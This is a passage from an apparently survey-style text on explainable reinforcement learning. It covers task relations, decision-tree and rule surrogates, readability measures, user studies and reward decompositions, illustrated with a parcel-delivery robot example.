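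Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the agent will complete the task if the dynamics are deterministic and the agent can bring about every condition in the machine from any state. It may not complete the task in the best way, because it plans each stage separately. Suppose one shelf is two steps from the robot and nine from the desk, and another is four steps from the robot and three from the desk. The robot goes to the nearer shelf and takes 11 steps instead of 7. A user who reads the skill machine could predict this detour.

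In Office World, the agent learned 11 skills once and used them for four tasks. One task was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, then patrol the rooms, without breaking any decorations at any point. Plain Q-learning never learned this task, while the skill machine did nearly as well as possible from the start. In a game with camera images, small errors in the skills added up and sometimes caused failures on the tasks with the hardest constraints.

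Further training can remove the detours. During this training, the agent learns its own values for the whole task, with help from the skill machine at the start. Its final policy may no longer match the machine, so the machine exactly describes only the policy before this training.

### Similarity scores

Exact relations require tasks with named features or goals. When these are missing, or when there are too many tasks to compare by hand, researchers often calculate how similar two tasks are. This loses information even when the weights are known. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if its stored values are exact, an agent that reuses old policies on a new task loses at most

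$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} \times \phi_{\max} \times \lVert \mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

compared with the best policy. Here $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature list at any step, and the last factor is the distance from the new weights to the closest old ones. For the parcel robot that distance is 2. With a discount factor of 0.95, the formula allows a loss of about 113, although no trip can earn more than 10. The distance would also be 2 if the penalty for mud had gone up from 3 to 5, but then the robot would have stayed on the dry route. So the distance alone can't tell a user whether the robot will behave differently.

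"Similar" also has several meanings. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) sorts the many definitions in use. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise separates measures that compare the tasks themselves, such as their dynamics or rewards, from measures that compare policies or the benefit of reusing what the agent has learned. The parcel robot's two tasks have identical dynamics, but their rewards differ on mud tiles and their policies differ at the fork. A user who is told only that the similarity is 0.9 doesn't know what was compared.

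Alam, Naghizadeh and Hoelzle (2023), in *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning*, estimate how similar two tasks are from the gaps between their rewards and between their dynamics. Reporting the two gaps separately would at least show whether the rewards or the dynamics had changed. In a four-room example, they moved the goal and shifted the doorways, slightly in one new task and further in another. As expected, the old policy was more useful in the task with the smaller changes. They also compared the old policy's actions with the best ones along the way, and found that it gave poor guidance for the last 4 actions in one task and the last 13 in the other. A user can check this finding much more easily than an overall similarity score, by watching what the policy does in those places.

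Similarity scores can be very useful for choosing which policies to reuse. In *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025), 28 agents learned different tasks at the same time. Each agent summarised 128 samples of its states, actions and rewards as a vector, a long list of numbers. It then requested policies from better-performing agents with similar vectors. On average, the agents failed on 2 tasks, compared with 18 when they worked alone. When they ignored similarity, their total return dropped from 26.0 to 20.1 out of a possible 28.

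When Nath and colleagues grouped the tasks by similarity, they recovered the four families they had designed, and even the order of difficulty. However, they could recognise these families because they already knew them. The vectors also depend on how the agents are behaving at the time. They found that poorly trained agents often had misleadingly similar vectors, so an agent requested policies only from agents that were doing better.

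Scores computed from a network's internals can also predict transfer, though less reliably. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot policy that takes camera images and written instructions, trained once for each of ten tasks. The researchers measured how training changed certain internal vectors and checked whether tasks with similar changes also benefited from the same policies. The correlation averaged 0.504 and ranged from 0.224 to 0.794 across the tasks. The paper doesn't identify what the tasks with similar changes have in common.

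### Learned maps of tasks

An embedding is a vector that a network learns as a description of a task, so tasks can be compared by the distance between their vectors. Groups of nearby vectors are easy to interpret if the tasks already have readable descriptions. In *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network turned temporal logic formulas into vectors. Tasks of the same type were less than 1.2 apart, and tasks of different types were more than 2.8 apart. But the types come from the formulas, so anyone who has the formulas can compare them without the vectors.

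Without descriptions of how tasks are related, researchers have to guess. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a map of 80 simulated control tasks. A task in which a one-legged robot has to hop lies far from most other tasks in its collection. The researchers hypothesize that its data are unusual, but the map can't confirm this or show how they are unusual.

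An embedding can look like a weighted sum of features. *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a new team battle in a strategy game as a mixture of battles the agents have already learned. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so a new battle might be 70% one old battle and 30% another. A network turns each mixture into a prediction model, and the software picks the mixture whose model best predicts what happens next in the new battle. The vectors for the old battles start as random directions, so no direction stands for an event such as losing a soldier. Unlike a weight of −3 on mud crossings, which subtracts 3 from the total for each crossing, a weight of 70% on an old battle doesn't mean that 70% of anything in the new battle is the same.

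### Which relations a user can check

A user can check a description if it rules out something they could observe or look up. "Only the penalty for mud has changed, from 3 to 1" is easy to check against the two lists of weights. If the supplier won't disclose the weights but records each trip's total reward, the user can count the deliveries, steps and mud crossings and see whether the totals match. "Deliver to any desk that is on both lists" rules out rewards for deliveries to other desks. "Collect the parcel, then deliver it, and never touch mud" rules out a successful trip on which the robot touched mud.

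Engineers can test whether a similarity score predicts transfer by training one agent with the old policy and another without it, which is a good reason to trust the score when choosing which policy to reuse. But a user can't tell from a similarity of 0.8 what the robot will do in the corridor, because the score doesn't rule out any behavior on a particular trip.

Exact descriptions can still be hard to read. A list of 11 desks out of 16 is exact, but "every desk upstairs except the two by the window" is easier to remember. So names for tasks like "upstairs" are useful to people, even though an agent doesn't need to learn those tasks separately. Nangue Tasse and colleagues say that people can understand tasks in this form, but their experiments, like those of Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, tested only how well and how quickly agents learned.

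An exact relation between tasks also may not hold between the policies learned for them. Suppose an engineer trains a separate network from scratch for each of the parcel robot's tasks. Even if the tasks differ only in the penalty for mud, the second network may also learn to avoid one of the corridors because its training went differently. If the robot instead calculates its values from stored feature counts and the new weights, any change in its route must come from the new penalty. With two separate networks, the user needs an explanation of the policy as well as the task.

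## Turning a policy into rules, trees and programs

A readable policy for the parcel robot's first task could be a small decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action:

- Is there mud on the direct route?
  - No: take the direct route.
  - Yes: does the detour add fewer than three steps?
    - Yes: take the detour.
    - No: drive through the mud.

The tests are the tree's nodes and the actions at the ends are its leaves, so this tree has two nodes and three leaves. A programmer could write the same policy as three if-then rules, or as a short program with one "if" inside another.

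Engineers can train such a policy directly or fit it to a trained network as a surrogate. Half of the surrogates in Saulières's survey are decision trees.

A surrogate can imitate a network trained by any method. But as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out, if a tree can't approximate the network well, the tree will perform badly. An ordinary tree tests one number at a time. Suppose a network plays Pong by comparing the ball's position with the paddle's. A tree can only imitate this with a long series of tests, such as whether the ball is left of 10, whether the paddle is left of 10, and whether the ball is left of 20. Training a tree directly could instead find a different strategy that suits a small tree.

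Trees are hard to train directly with the many small adjustments used for networks. A tiny change to a threshold usually changes no action, so it gives the training algorithm no information about whether it helped. Differentiable decision trees avoid this problem by making every test a matter of degree. Saulières describes a 2019 version by Silva and colleagues that trains this soft tree and then turns each node into an ordinary yes-or-no test. This conversion is approximate, so the finished tree may act slightly differently from the trained one.

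### Copying a network into a tree

Many later methods build on VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. The software runs the network in the environment and records the states it visits.
2. It labels each state with the action the network would take there.
3. It draws a training set from these states, picking a state more often if a wrong action there could be costly.
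4. It fits a decision tree to the training set.
5. It runs the new tree, adds the states the tree visits to the collection, and goes back to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the tree that performed best.

The network supplies the labels in every round, but after the first round the tree chooses the actions. A tree that makes one mistake ends up in states the network never visits, so it needs examples of what to do there. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tested this on simple control tasks and simulated robots in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. Surrogates trained only on states the network visited did worse than surrogates also trained on states they visited themselves.

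The weight of a state in step 3 is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_{a} Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of following the network from state $s$, and the second term is the value of the worst action there. Suppose the parcel robot is in a corridor, four steps from the desk. Its value is $10 - 4 = 6$. The worst it can do is step backwards, which wastes two steps and leaves a value of 4, so the weight is 2. Now suppose it is at the top of a staircase, two steps from the desk. Its value is 8, but if it drives down the stairs, it pays for one step and never delivers, for a value of −1. The weight is 9, so the staircase appears in the training set four and a half times as often as an equally common corridor state.

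On a version of Atari Pong that gives the agent positions instead of pixels, Bastani and colleagues produced a tree with fewer than 1,000 nodes that played perfectly. Across their tasks, VIPER's trees could be about a tenth the size of trees made without the weights. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees still aren't the best possible for their size.

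Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove things about them. In a toy version of Pong, they used a solver to try to prove that the tree would never miss the ball. The solver found a case where the tree missed. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem.

### High agreement, low return

Researchers often measure a surrogate's faithfulness as the percentage of states in which it takes the same action as the network. Suppose the parcel robot's usual trip takes 20 steps and passes the staircase once. A tree that copies the network everywhere except at the staircase agrees with it on 95% of the steps but never delivers a parcel.

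Bastani and colleagues prove that this can happen in an extreme form. In their example, the best possible return is $T$, the number of steps in the task. Someone choosing between two policies by their agreement with the network would pick the one that always goes left, which disagrees on only a few steps, however long the task is, and earns nothing. The other policy always goes right and earns $T - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is less than 1, even though it disagrees on a large share of the steps.

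In practice, too, an imitation that agrees with a network more often can earn less. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) imitated networks that play LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently. For one network, a decision tree agreed on 78.0% of states but earned 45.6% of the network's return. Logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the features, agreed on 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's return.

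Perfect agreement between a surrogate and its network can also be uninformative. One of their Ms. Pac-Man networks took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so its surrogate was a tree with a single leaf.

Because of results like the one on LunarLander, Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and agreement as secondary. That makes sense if the surrogate will replace the network. If the network will still choose the actions, a surrogate that lands twice as well is a poor explanation of why the network lands badly, and disagreement on a quarter of the states is a serious fault. Even high agreement is measured only on the kinds of states in the test, so it may not hold in a new building.

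### Rules that choose a skill

Sets of rules that pick every small movement quickly grow large. NUDGE, a rule-based method from 2023, needs 16 rules with 46 conditions to play Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and surfaces for oxygen. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEXUS, a method that shortens the rules by having them choose between skills instead of individual movements. Each skill is a neural network trained for one purpose, such as rescuing divers, and it picks the movements.

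The agent's state is a list of objects with their positions, so a rule can refer to "diver" or "enemy". The experiments took this list directly from the game, which avoids the labelling errors that a camera would introduce. Each skill has a reward of its own, and all of them learn from everything the agent does, even while another skill is in control. At every step, the agent chooses a skill again. NEXUS has three variants, which differ in how they do this:

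- In the neural variant, another network estimates how much game reward each skill would lead to, and the agent uses the best one.
- In the symbolic variant, fixed rules pick the skill.
- In the mixed variant, rules decide which skills are allowed, and a network chooses between them.

Under the symbolic variant's rules for Seaquest, the agent in effect surfaces if oxygen is low or every diver is on board. Otherwise, it fights if an enemy is close. If no enemy is close, it rescues a diver if there is one and fights if there isn't. The mixed variant always allows fighting, and it allows rescuing when there is a diver and surfacing when oxygen is low or every diver is on board.

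A language model drafted the skills and rules from the game manuals, along with the rewards for the Atari skills. Emunds and colleagues then adjusted thresholds, reordered the rules and rebalanced rewards by hand. The rules were therefore written before training, not extracted from a trained network, and the skills were trained to work under them.

The table gives average results on Seaquest and Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo climbs platforms to reach her child. PPO and PQN are ordinary networks without skills, and BlendRL is an older method that mixes rules with a network.

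| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Kangaroo score | Level completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 550 | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 950 | 47% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 1,889 | 71% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 | 84% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 | 86% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 1,522 | 110% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 1,956 | 102% |

All three variants got further towards the goals in the game manuals than the ordinary networks, which mostly learned whatever earned points fastest, such as shooting enemies in Seaquest. However, BlendRL collected more divers than any version of NEXUS, and both older rule-based methods did better on Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute much of the older methods' success, at least on simplified games, to detailed handwritten rules. The results also vary a lot between training runs. The neural variant's Kangaroo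 score has a standard deviation of 1,771, almost as large as the score itself.

The third test was Crafter, a survival game about gathering resources and making tools. NEXUS learned all five skills the language model had proposed, while an ordinary network concentrated on some of them.

Emunds and colleagues also tested the agents on games made easier after training. With all the enemies removed from Seaquest, PPO, PQN and the neural variant scored 0. The symbolic variant's score rose from 2,229 to 9,417, and it collected 41 divers, while the mixed variant's score rose slightly to 2,483. Someone who had read the symbolic rules could have predicted that the symbolic variant's score would rise, because the rules send the submarine to any diver it can reach when no enemy is close. The mixed rules always allow fighting, which may be why that variant gained less. In Kangaroo without threats, however,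 level completion fell from 84% to 52% for the symbolic variant and from 86% to 72% for the mixed variant. In Crafter without the need to drink, all three variants did as well as before or better.

### What stays hidden inside a skill

Emunds and colleagues say that NEXUS explains why the agent selected a skill and what the skill's training rewarded, but not how the skill picks its movements. For example, a reader of the rules can tell that the submarine will surface when oxygen is low, but not whether it will go around a shark above it or straight into it.

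How much this matters depends on how the designer divides behaviour into skills. Suppose the parcel robot had two skills, "fetch the parcel" and "deliver it", and one rule that chose between them based on whether it was carrying a parcel. This policy would be easy to read, but the rule wouldn't show why the robot took the muddy or dry route, because that choice would happen inside "deliver it". For the rules to explain the turn at the fork, designers would have to make "take the dry route" a separate skill.

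A skill's reward also specifies only what its designer wanted. A network trained to collect divers may have learned to do it badly, or in a way nobody expected, and reading the reward won't show this.

The mixed variant's rules leave more of its choices unexplained. In Seaquest, it used the rescue skill in only about 30% of the steps where the rules allowed it. The rule "Rescuing is allowed when there is a diver" is true, but a user who read it as a prediction would usually be wrong. The unexplained choices also affect performance, which fell in both Atari games when Emunds and colleagues replaced them with random choices among the allowed skills.

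### Too big to read

A decision tree can imitate a policy faithfully and still be too large for a person to understand as a whole. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) used trees to imitate the networks of a group of simulated drones and reached 97.9% agreement. Each drone's tree had about 1,800 nodes. That size suited their purpose, which was to check the trees with software. The software calculated a 0.3% probability of a collision, below their limit of 1%, and simulations of the original networks gave similar results. A person could trace any single decision through at most 15 tests, but could not keep the whole tree in mind.

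*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that one can always list the tests that led to an action in a VIPER tree, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves.

Good features make trees more accurate for their size. Farooq and Iqbal got only 78.2% agreement using the drones' raw observations. The 50 features they designed, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised agreement to its final level. Features that compare two objects can also replace the staircase of tests in the Pong example with a single test.

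The other approach, called pruning, is to cut the tree down afterwards. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared three methods on trees that started with up to 1,024 leaves. One cuts everything below a certain depth. Another stops splitting when nearly all the examples at a node have the same action. The third, which they developed, runs the tree, counts how often it uses each node and removes the least-used ones. It then runs the smaller tree and puts nodes back if the return has dropped too far. After every cut, the software merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing what it does.

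Their own method did best in most environments. These are some of its results on a version of LunarLander with continuous engine power, where 200 counts as solving the task:

| Leaves | Average return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 116, so a smaller tree isn't always worse. But returns varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 90 or more, so the trees' exact ranking may be due to chance.

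Some tasks were too hard for trees even before pruning. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the network scored 8,898 and the tree with up to 1,024 leaves scored 5,023. On the standard version of LunarLander, the tree beat the network by 233 to 149, so again it works better as a controller than as an explanation.

Pruning by visit count can remove nodes that are rarely used but crucial, as Ringer and Tokic recognise. Checking the return protects these nodes only if the test runs include the situations they are for. If the parcel robot's building has a fire drill once a year, the branch for fire drills will look useless in any test without a drill. A cut that preserves the return can also make the tree a less accurate description of the network, because the check doesn't measure agreement between the two.

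Showing people only the top of a tree is simpler than pruning it, but it can mislead them. Qian and colleagues print their trees cut to a depth of three but report agreement and return only for the full trees, so readers can't tell how well the printed trees perform.

### Measuring readability by machine

Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves. Emunds and colleagues count conditions and the average number of checks needed to reach a decision, which is 3 for symbolic NEXUS and 23.56 for NUDGE. These counts leave out the networks inside NEXUS's skills, so they compare all of NUDGE with only the top layer of NEXUS.

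Counting parts doesn't work for comparing different kinds of policy, because a leaf in a tree isn't equivalent to a weight in a network. Kohler and colleagues propose two measures that apply to any policy. They use the time a computer takes to pick one action as a proxy for how hard it would be for a person to work out that action, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for how hard it would be to read the whole policy. A large tree can still take little time per action, since each decision uses only one path through it.

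To compare policies fairly, Kohler and colleagues rewrite each one as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time. They call this unfolding. Standard software does many calculations at once, so it runs a big network almost as fast as a small one. Before unfolding, policies of the same kind but very different sizes got nearly identical scores.

They made about 40,000 surrogates: trees, linear formulas, small networks and oblique trees, whose nodes test weighted sums of features. Trees ran faster than networks, but a network could take up less space. No kind of policy was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of return and readability on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong. More readable policies didn't always get lower returns, but none of the surrogates solved Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers.

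These measures take little computation and give consistent results, so they are useful for comparing thousands of policies, but they don't measure human understanding. A computer multiplies 22.592 by the speed of a cart about as easily as it checks whether the speed is above zero, but most people can do only the second in their heads. Renaming "vertical speed" to "F13" makes a program slightly shorter and much harder to follow. Kohler and colleagues support their measures by showing that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, for instance that trees are easier to understand than equations. They also show that software can verify networks with better scores in less time, but this doesn't show that people find those networks easier to understand.

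### Whether people can use a readable policy

Qian and colleagues showed 50 people a decision tree and four situations from Ms. Pac-Man, and asked them to work out which action the tree would choose in each. They recorded the participants' answers and response times, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

The study provides little evidence that people understood the policy. No comparison group received a different explanation or no explanation, and the paper charts the answers without stating an overall accuracy. The tree's features were numbers with no known meaning, which a network had computed from the screen, so a participant could follow every branch correctly without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. It is also unclear which tree the participants used. The four questions list values for features 2, 4 and 12, all but one in the hundreds or thousands,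 whereas the printed tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81.

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) report a clearer result from a larger study in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*. The 231 participants watched a one-minute video of a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway, then four short clips. After each clip, they predicted what the car would do next and said how confident they were. They then answered the same questions again with a description of the car's policy in front of them. Each person got one of four descriptions containing the same information: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or a program.

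The main score rewards people for being confident when they are right and penalises them for being confident when they are wrong:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{\text{after},i}\,\delta_{\text{after},i} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{\text{before},i}\,\delta_{\text{before},i}$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $c$ is confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who was wrong with confidence 0.8 and then right with confidence 0.6 gains $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$ on that question.

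People with the tree predicted best. The researchers estimate that they got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the paragraph. On the score, the tree was 2.5 points ahead of the simplified text, and the program was 1.4 points ahead of the simplified text.

Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. They found the program the hardest of the four forms to use, and one called it "functionally useless". Trust did not differ significantly between the forms. A developer who chose the format users preferred would therefore have left them worse at predicting the car.

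The more computer science experience people reported, the worse the two texts did compared with the tree and the program, but only 46 participants had any such experience.

In the study by Siu and colleagues, by contrast, decision trees were no better than raw formulas. This may be because the tasks differed. Predicting the car's next move means following one path through a tree, while Siu's participants had to judge whether every plan that met a specification would win, which means considering all the paths at once. A tree may help much more with the first task than the second.

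The car's tree was also very small, with a depth of three, which allows at most seven tests and eight leaves. Its features were familiar from driving. The researchers took it from a collection of policies that people had specified, so it was probably tidier than a tree extracted from a network. Ringer and Tokic's pruned LunarLander tree has four times as many leaves, and each drone's tree in Farooq and Iqbal's work has over two hundred times as many.

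## Giving reasons for a single action

Anyone can find the reason for a decision tree's action by following the branch that led to it. A neural network has no branches, so software has to compute a reason from the rewards the agent expects, the effects of the action, what would have happened otherwise, or the inputs that affected the choice.

### Expected rewards, split by source

The parcel robot's network outputs 4 for the dry turning and 3 for the muddy one, with no record of what went into either number. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, trained an agent that keeps the parts separate. It learns one Q-value for each type of reward and adds them up to choose an action:

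$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $Q_c$ counts only rewards of type $c$. When the task is a weighted sum of reward features, $Q_c$ is the weight of a feature times its feature count. In the robot's first task, the parts are:

| | Delivery | Steps | Mud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry route | 10 | −6 | 0 | 4 |
| Muddy route | 10 | −4 | −3 | 3 |
| Dry minus muddy | 0 | −2 | +3 | +1 |

Both routes earn 10 for the delivery, so the delivery can't explain the choice. The remaining differences are −2 for steps and +3 for mud, or in words, "two more steps, but no mud". In the second task the mud difference is only +1, which doesn't make up for the two extra steps, so the robot takes the muddy route.

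Users usually see these parts as a row of bars for each action. With many types of reward, the rows get long. A 2019 method by Juozapaitis and colleagues shortens them to the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. If an action has advantages worth 6, 2 and 1 and disadvantages worth 5 in total, the user only needs to see the advantage worth 6.

All the parts have to describe the same policy, so during training the update for each part must use the next action the agent would really take, which depends on the total. If each part used its own best next action, the mud part for the muddy turning would be 0, because a robot that only had to avoid mud could turn round before reaching it. The parts would then no longer add up to the robot's Q-value.

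The method also needs a designer to label the rewards by type before training. If a robot gets only one overall score at the end of each trip, the chart has a single bar and can't show which types of reward favored an action.

### Expected rewards, split by time

The bars don't show when the rewards will come, and that timing decided the drone's choice between the coins and the treasure chest. Towers and colleagues explain the choice with a method they call Temporal Reward Decomposition. The network outputs each of the next $N$ expected rewards separately, plus a single number for all the rewards after that. For the drone, one list has four coins in a row and the other has only zeros until the treasure chest, so a reader can see that the coins come sooner.

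The network learns these lists by comparing predictions made one step apart. For example, its current prediction for three steps ahead should match its prediction for two steps ahead after the next move, apart from the discount. When Towers and colleagues trained only the total, the network did not learn the right lists, which makes sense because many different lists have the same total.

They retrained existing agents for three Atari games this way. With 25 separate predictions, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout (the original scored 387), 1,444 in Space Invaders (originally 1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (originally 2,433). Training was about 10% slower. The charts describe only the retrained agents, so a developer who wants to explain an original agent has to assume that both make decisions in the same way.

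A chart for Space Invaders shows a likely reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often the agent can shoot. In the submarine game Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared firing now with doing nothing. The two charts differed by one early spike and one later spike and then matched, so waiting would only delay the reward. But they had to know the game to work this out, because the chart doesn't show what a reward is for.

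*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits values by source and time together. If the mud is on the second tile of the muddy route, the parcel robot's choice looks like this:

| Step | Muddy route | Dry route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1, and −3 for mud | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1, and +10 for delivery | −1 |
| 5 | | −1 |
| 6 | | −1, and +10 for delivery |

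This is the most complete account of the numbers, but it has 13 entries for a choice between two short routes. Expected rewards are also averages, so a predicted reward of 5 at step 6 could mean a certain 5 or an even chance of 10 or 0. An operator might want to treat those cases differently.

### When the values don't choose the action

Anderson's agent takes the action with the highest total, so the bars show exactly the numbers that determined its choice. PPO, a popular training method, instead uses one network to output a probability for each action and a second, called the critic, to estimate future rewards. Towers and colleagues note that the critic's estimates are used for learning, whereas a Q-learning agent's values are part of its policy.

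Suppose the parcel robot's action network gives the dry turning a probability of 90%, while its critic estimates 3.5 for the dry route and 3.8 for the muddy one. When the robot takes the dry turning, an explanation based on the critic would give reasons for taking the muddy one. Even if the critic and the action network agreed, the critic's estimates would not be the reason for the turn. An engineer can test whether values determine the robot's choice by changing them. If the robot chooses by Q-values, adding 2 to the value of the muddy turning sends it through the mud, whereas deleting a critic after training leaves every turn unchanged.

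Even when an agent does use its values to choose actions, those values can predict the future inaccurately. Anderson and colleagues found this in their own agent, which played a simple strategy game and had to attack something at every turn. Its bars showed heavy predicted losses from damaging friendly units, even for many attacks on enemies, although the trained agent seemed never to attack a friend when it had another option. The cause was the training method, SARSA, which updates a value using the action the agent actually takes next, and some of those actions are random during training. Q-learning uses the best next action instead.

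The same thing could happen to the parcel robot at the top of the stairs. Suppose it moves in one of four directions at random on 10% of its training steps, and a fall gives a reward of −20. On the tile by the stairs, it falls 2.5% of the time, so SARSA subtracts 0.5 from the value of passing there. After training, the random moves stop and the robot never falls, but the 0.5 remains. A bar labelled "falls: −0.5" would then be faithful, because that number affects the route, but it would wrongly predict that the robot sometimes falls. This is probably the most useful bar on the chart for a developer.

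### Causes and effects

People usually explain an action by what it leads to. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, generate explanations of this form from a causal graph, as follows:

1. A person draws a graph of the important quantities in the environment. Each arrow means that one quantity affects another when the agent takes a certain action.
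2. While the agent trains, software uses its experience to estimate how large each effect is.
3. To answer "why?", the software follows the arrows from the action to the reward. It reports the immediate effect and the quantities that directly earn the reward, and leaves out the steps between them.
4. To answer "why not?", it does the same for the action the user expected and reports where the two chains differ.

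In an example from StarCraft II, a strategy game about building a base and an army, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks. The agent has one depot, and according to the causal model, the barracks would have been the better choice if it had three. The software's answer is that a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots to reach its goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

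In a study with 120 people, these explanations led to better predictions of the agent's behaviour and higher satisfaction than the baseline explanations. They had no significant effect on trust.

However, the goal in the answer comes from the person's graph, and the estimated effects describe the game. Neither comes from the network that chose the action. If a fault in training made the agent build depots for no good reason, the software would still explain the action as a way to destroy more enemies.

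*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) partly addresses this by adding a decision tree that imitates the policy. The researchers also asked 30 people to explain an agent's behaviour in their own words and collected 240 explanations. Most of the explanations mentioned a later action that depended on the current one, such as training soldiers now in order to attack afterwards, so the method also predicts which later action the current one makes possible and includes it in the answer. In a study with 90 people and three scenarios, it did better than two baselines. The tree is still a surrogate, so the answers are only as faithful to the policy as the tree is.

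### How strongly a reward or danger affects a place

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent as it is and train extra models beside it, called influence predictors. There is one for each source of reward, and it learns from the agent's own experience. Its update rule moves $U_c(s_t,a_t)$ towards

$$|r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1}, a')$$

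where $r^c_{t+1}$ is the reward from source $c$ after the action. The rule resembles Q-learning, but it ignores all the other rewards and turns penalties into positive numbers. The predictor for mud therefore measures how quickly the robot could get to the mud if it tried.

Suppose the mud is on the second tile of the muddy route and carries a penalty of 3, and the discount factor is 0.5, as in the researchers' first experiment. Counting only one crossing, the muddy turning has an influence of $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. The dry turning has an influence of $3 \times 0.5^3 = 0.375$, even though a robot that stays on the dry route never touches mud, because the robot could still go back and reach the mud on its fourth step.

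When a user asks why the agent didn't do something else, the software simulates the agent's route and the user's route, averages each influence along both, and fills in a template. One resulting explanation is "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." Someone who reads this could block off the stairs. But the explanation can be wrong. If a corridor passes close to a staircase and the agent never slips, the stairs pose no danger. Even if the agent avoids the corridor only because that route is longer, the software would still mention the stairs.

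Because the predictors are separate from the policy, Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested how well they match it. In a small grid world, the combined predictors picked the agent's action 72% of the time, and more than 90% of the time in places where an influence was strong. The second experiment used Crafter, with 15 predictors and a different training method. The predictors' combined values were within about 3% of the agent's values on average, but they picked its action only 73% of the time. Two actions often have almost the same value, so a small error can reverse the choice.

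The first study had 81 participants, who predicted whether an agent would go up or down around obstacles to reach a goal. In the first round, the researchers decided which objects were dangerous only after each participant had guessed, so that everyone guessed wrong. Participants then saw either one of three explanations or just the correct answer, and made two more predictions with the same dangerous objects.

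| Explanation | Both later predictions right |
|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Average Q-value of each route | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Only the difference from no explanation was statistically significant. The Experiential Explanation also named the dangerous objects, while the numbers and the heatmap did not. A plain note that blue squares are dangerous might have worked just as well.

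In the second study, 96 people watched an agent called Jade look for a diamond in Crafter. The researchers swapped the game's pictures for unrelated ones so that nobody could rely on knowing the game. In the Experiential Explanation group, 13 of the 32 people predicted Jade's choice correctly before any explanation, and 23 got a new question right after it. The group that saw Jade's values stayed at 9 of 32, and the group with no explanation went from 12 to 11.

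People with Experiential Explanations were also much better at ranking what mattered to Jade after each choice, with an average squared error of 1.19, compared with 3.09 and 3.63 for the other groups. But their explanation had listed Jade's next priorities, so the ranking partly tested whether they had read it. Some still felt that something was missing, and one wrote that the descriptions covered what Jade was doing "but not necessarily why".

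### What would have happened otherwise

Simulating the user's route is a direct way to answer "why not?". The software makes the agent take the other action once, lets it continue as usual and compares the outcomes. The parcel robot would have arrived two steps sooner but crossed the mud, for a total of 3 instead of 4. If there is no simulator, the software can use a world model, a network that has learned to predict the next state from the current state and an action.

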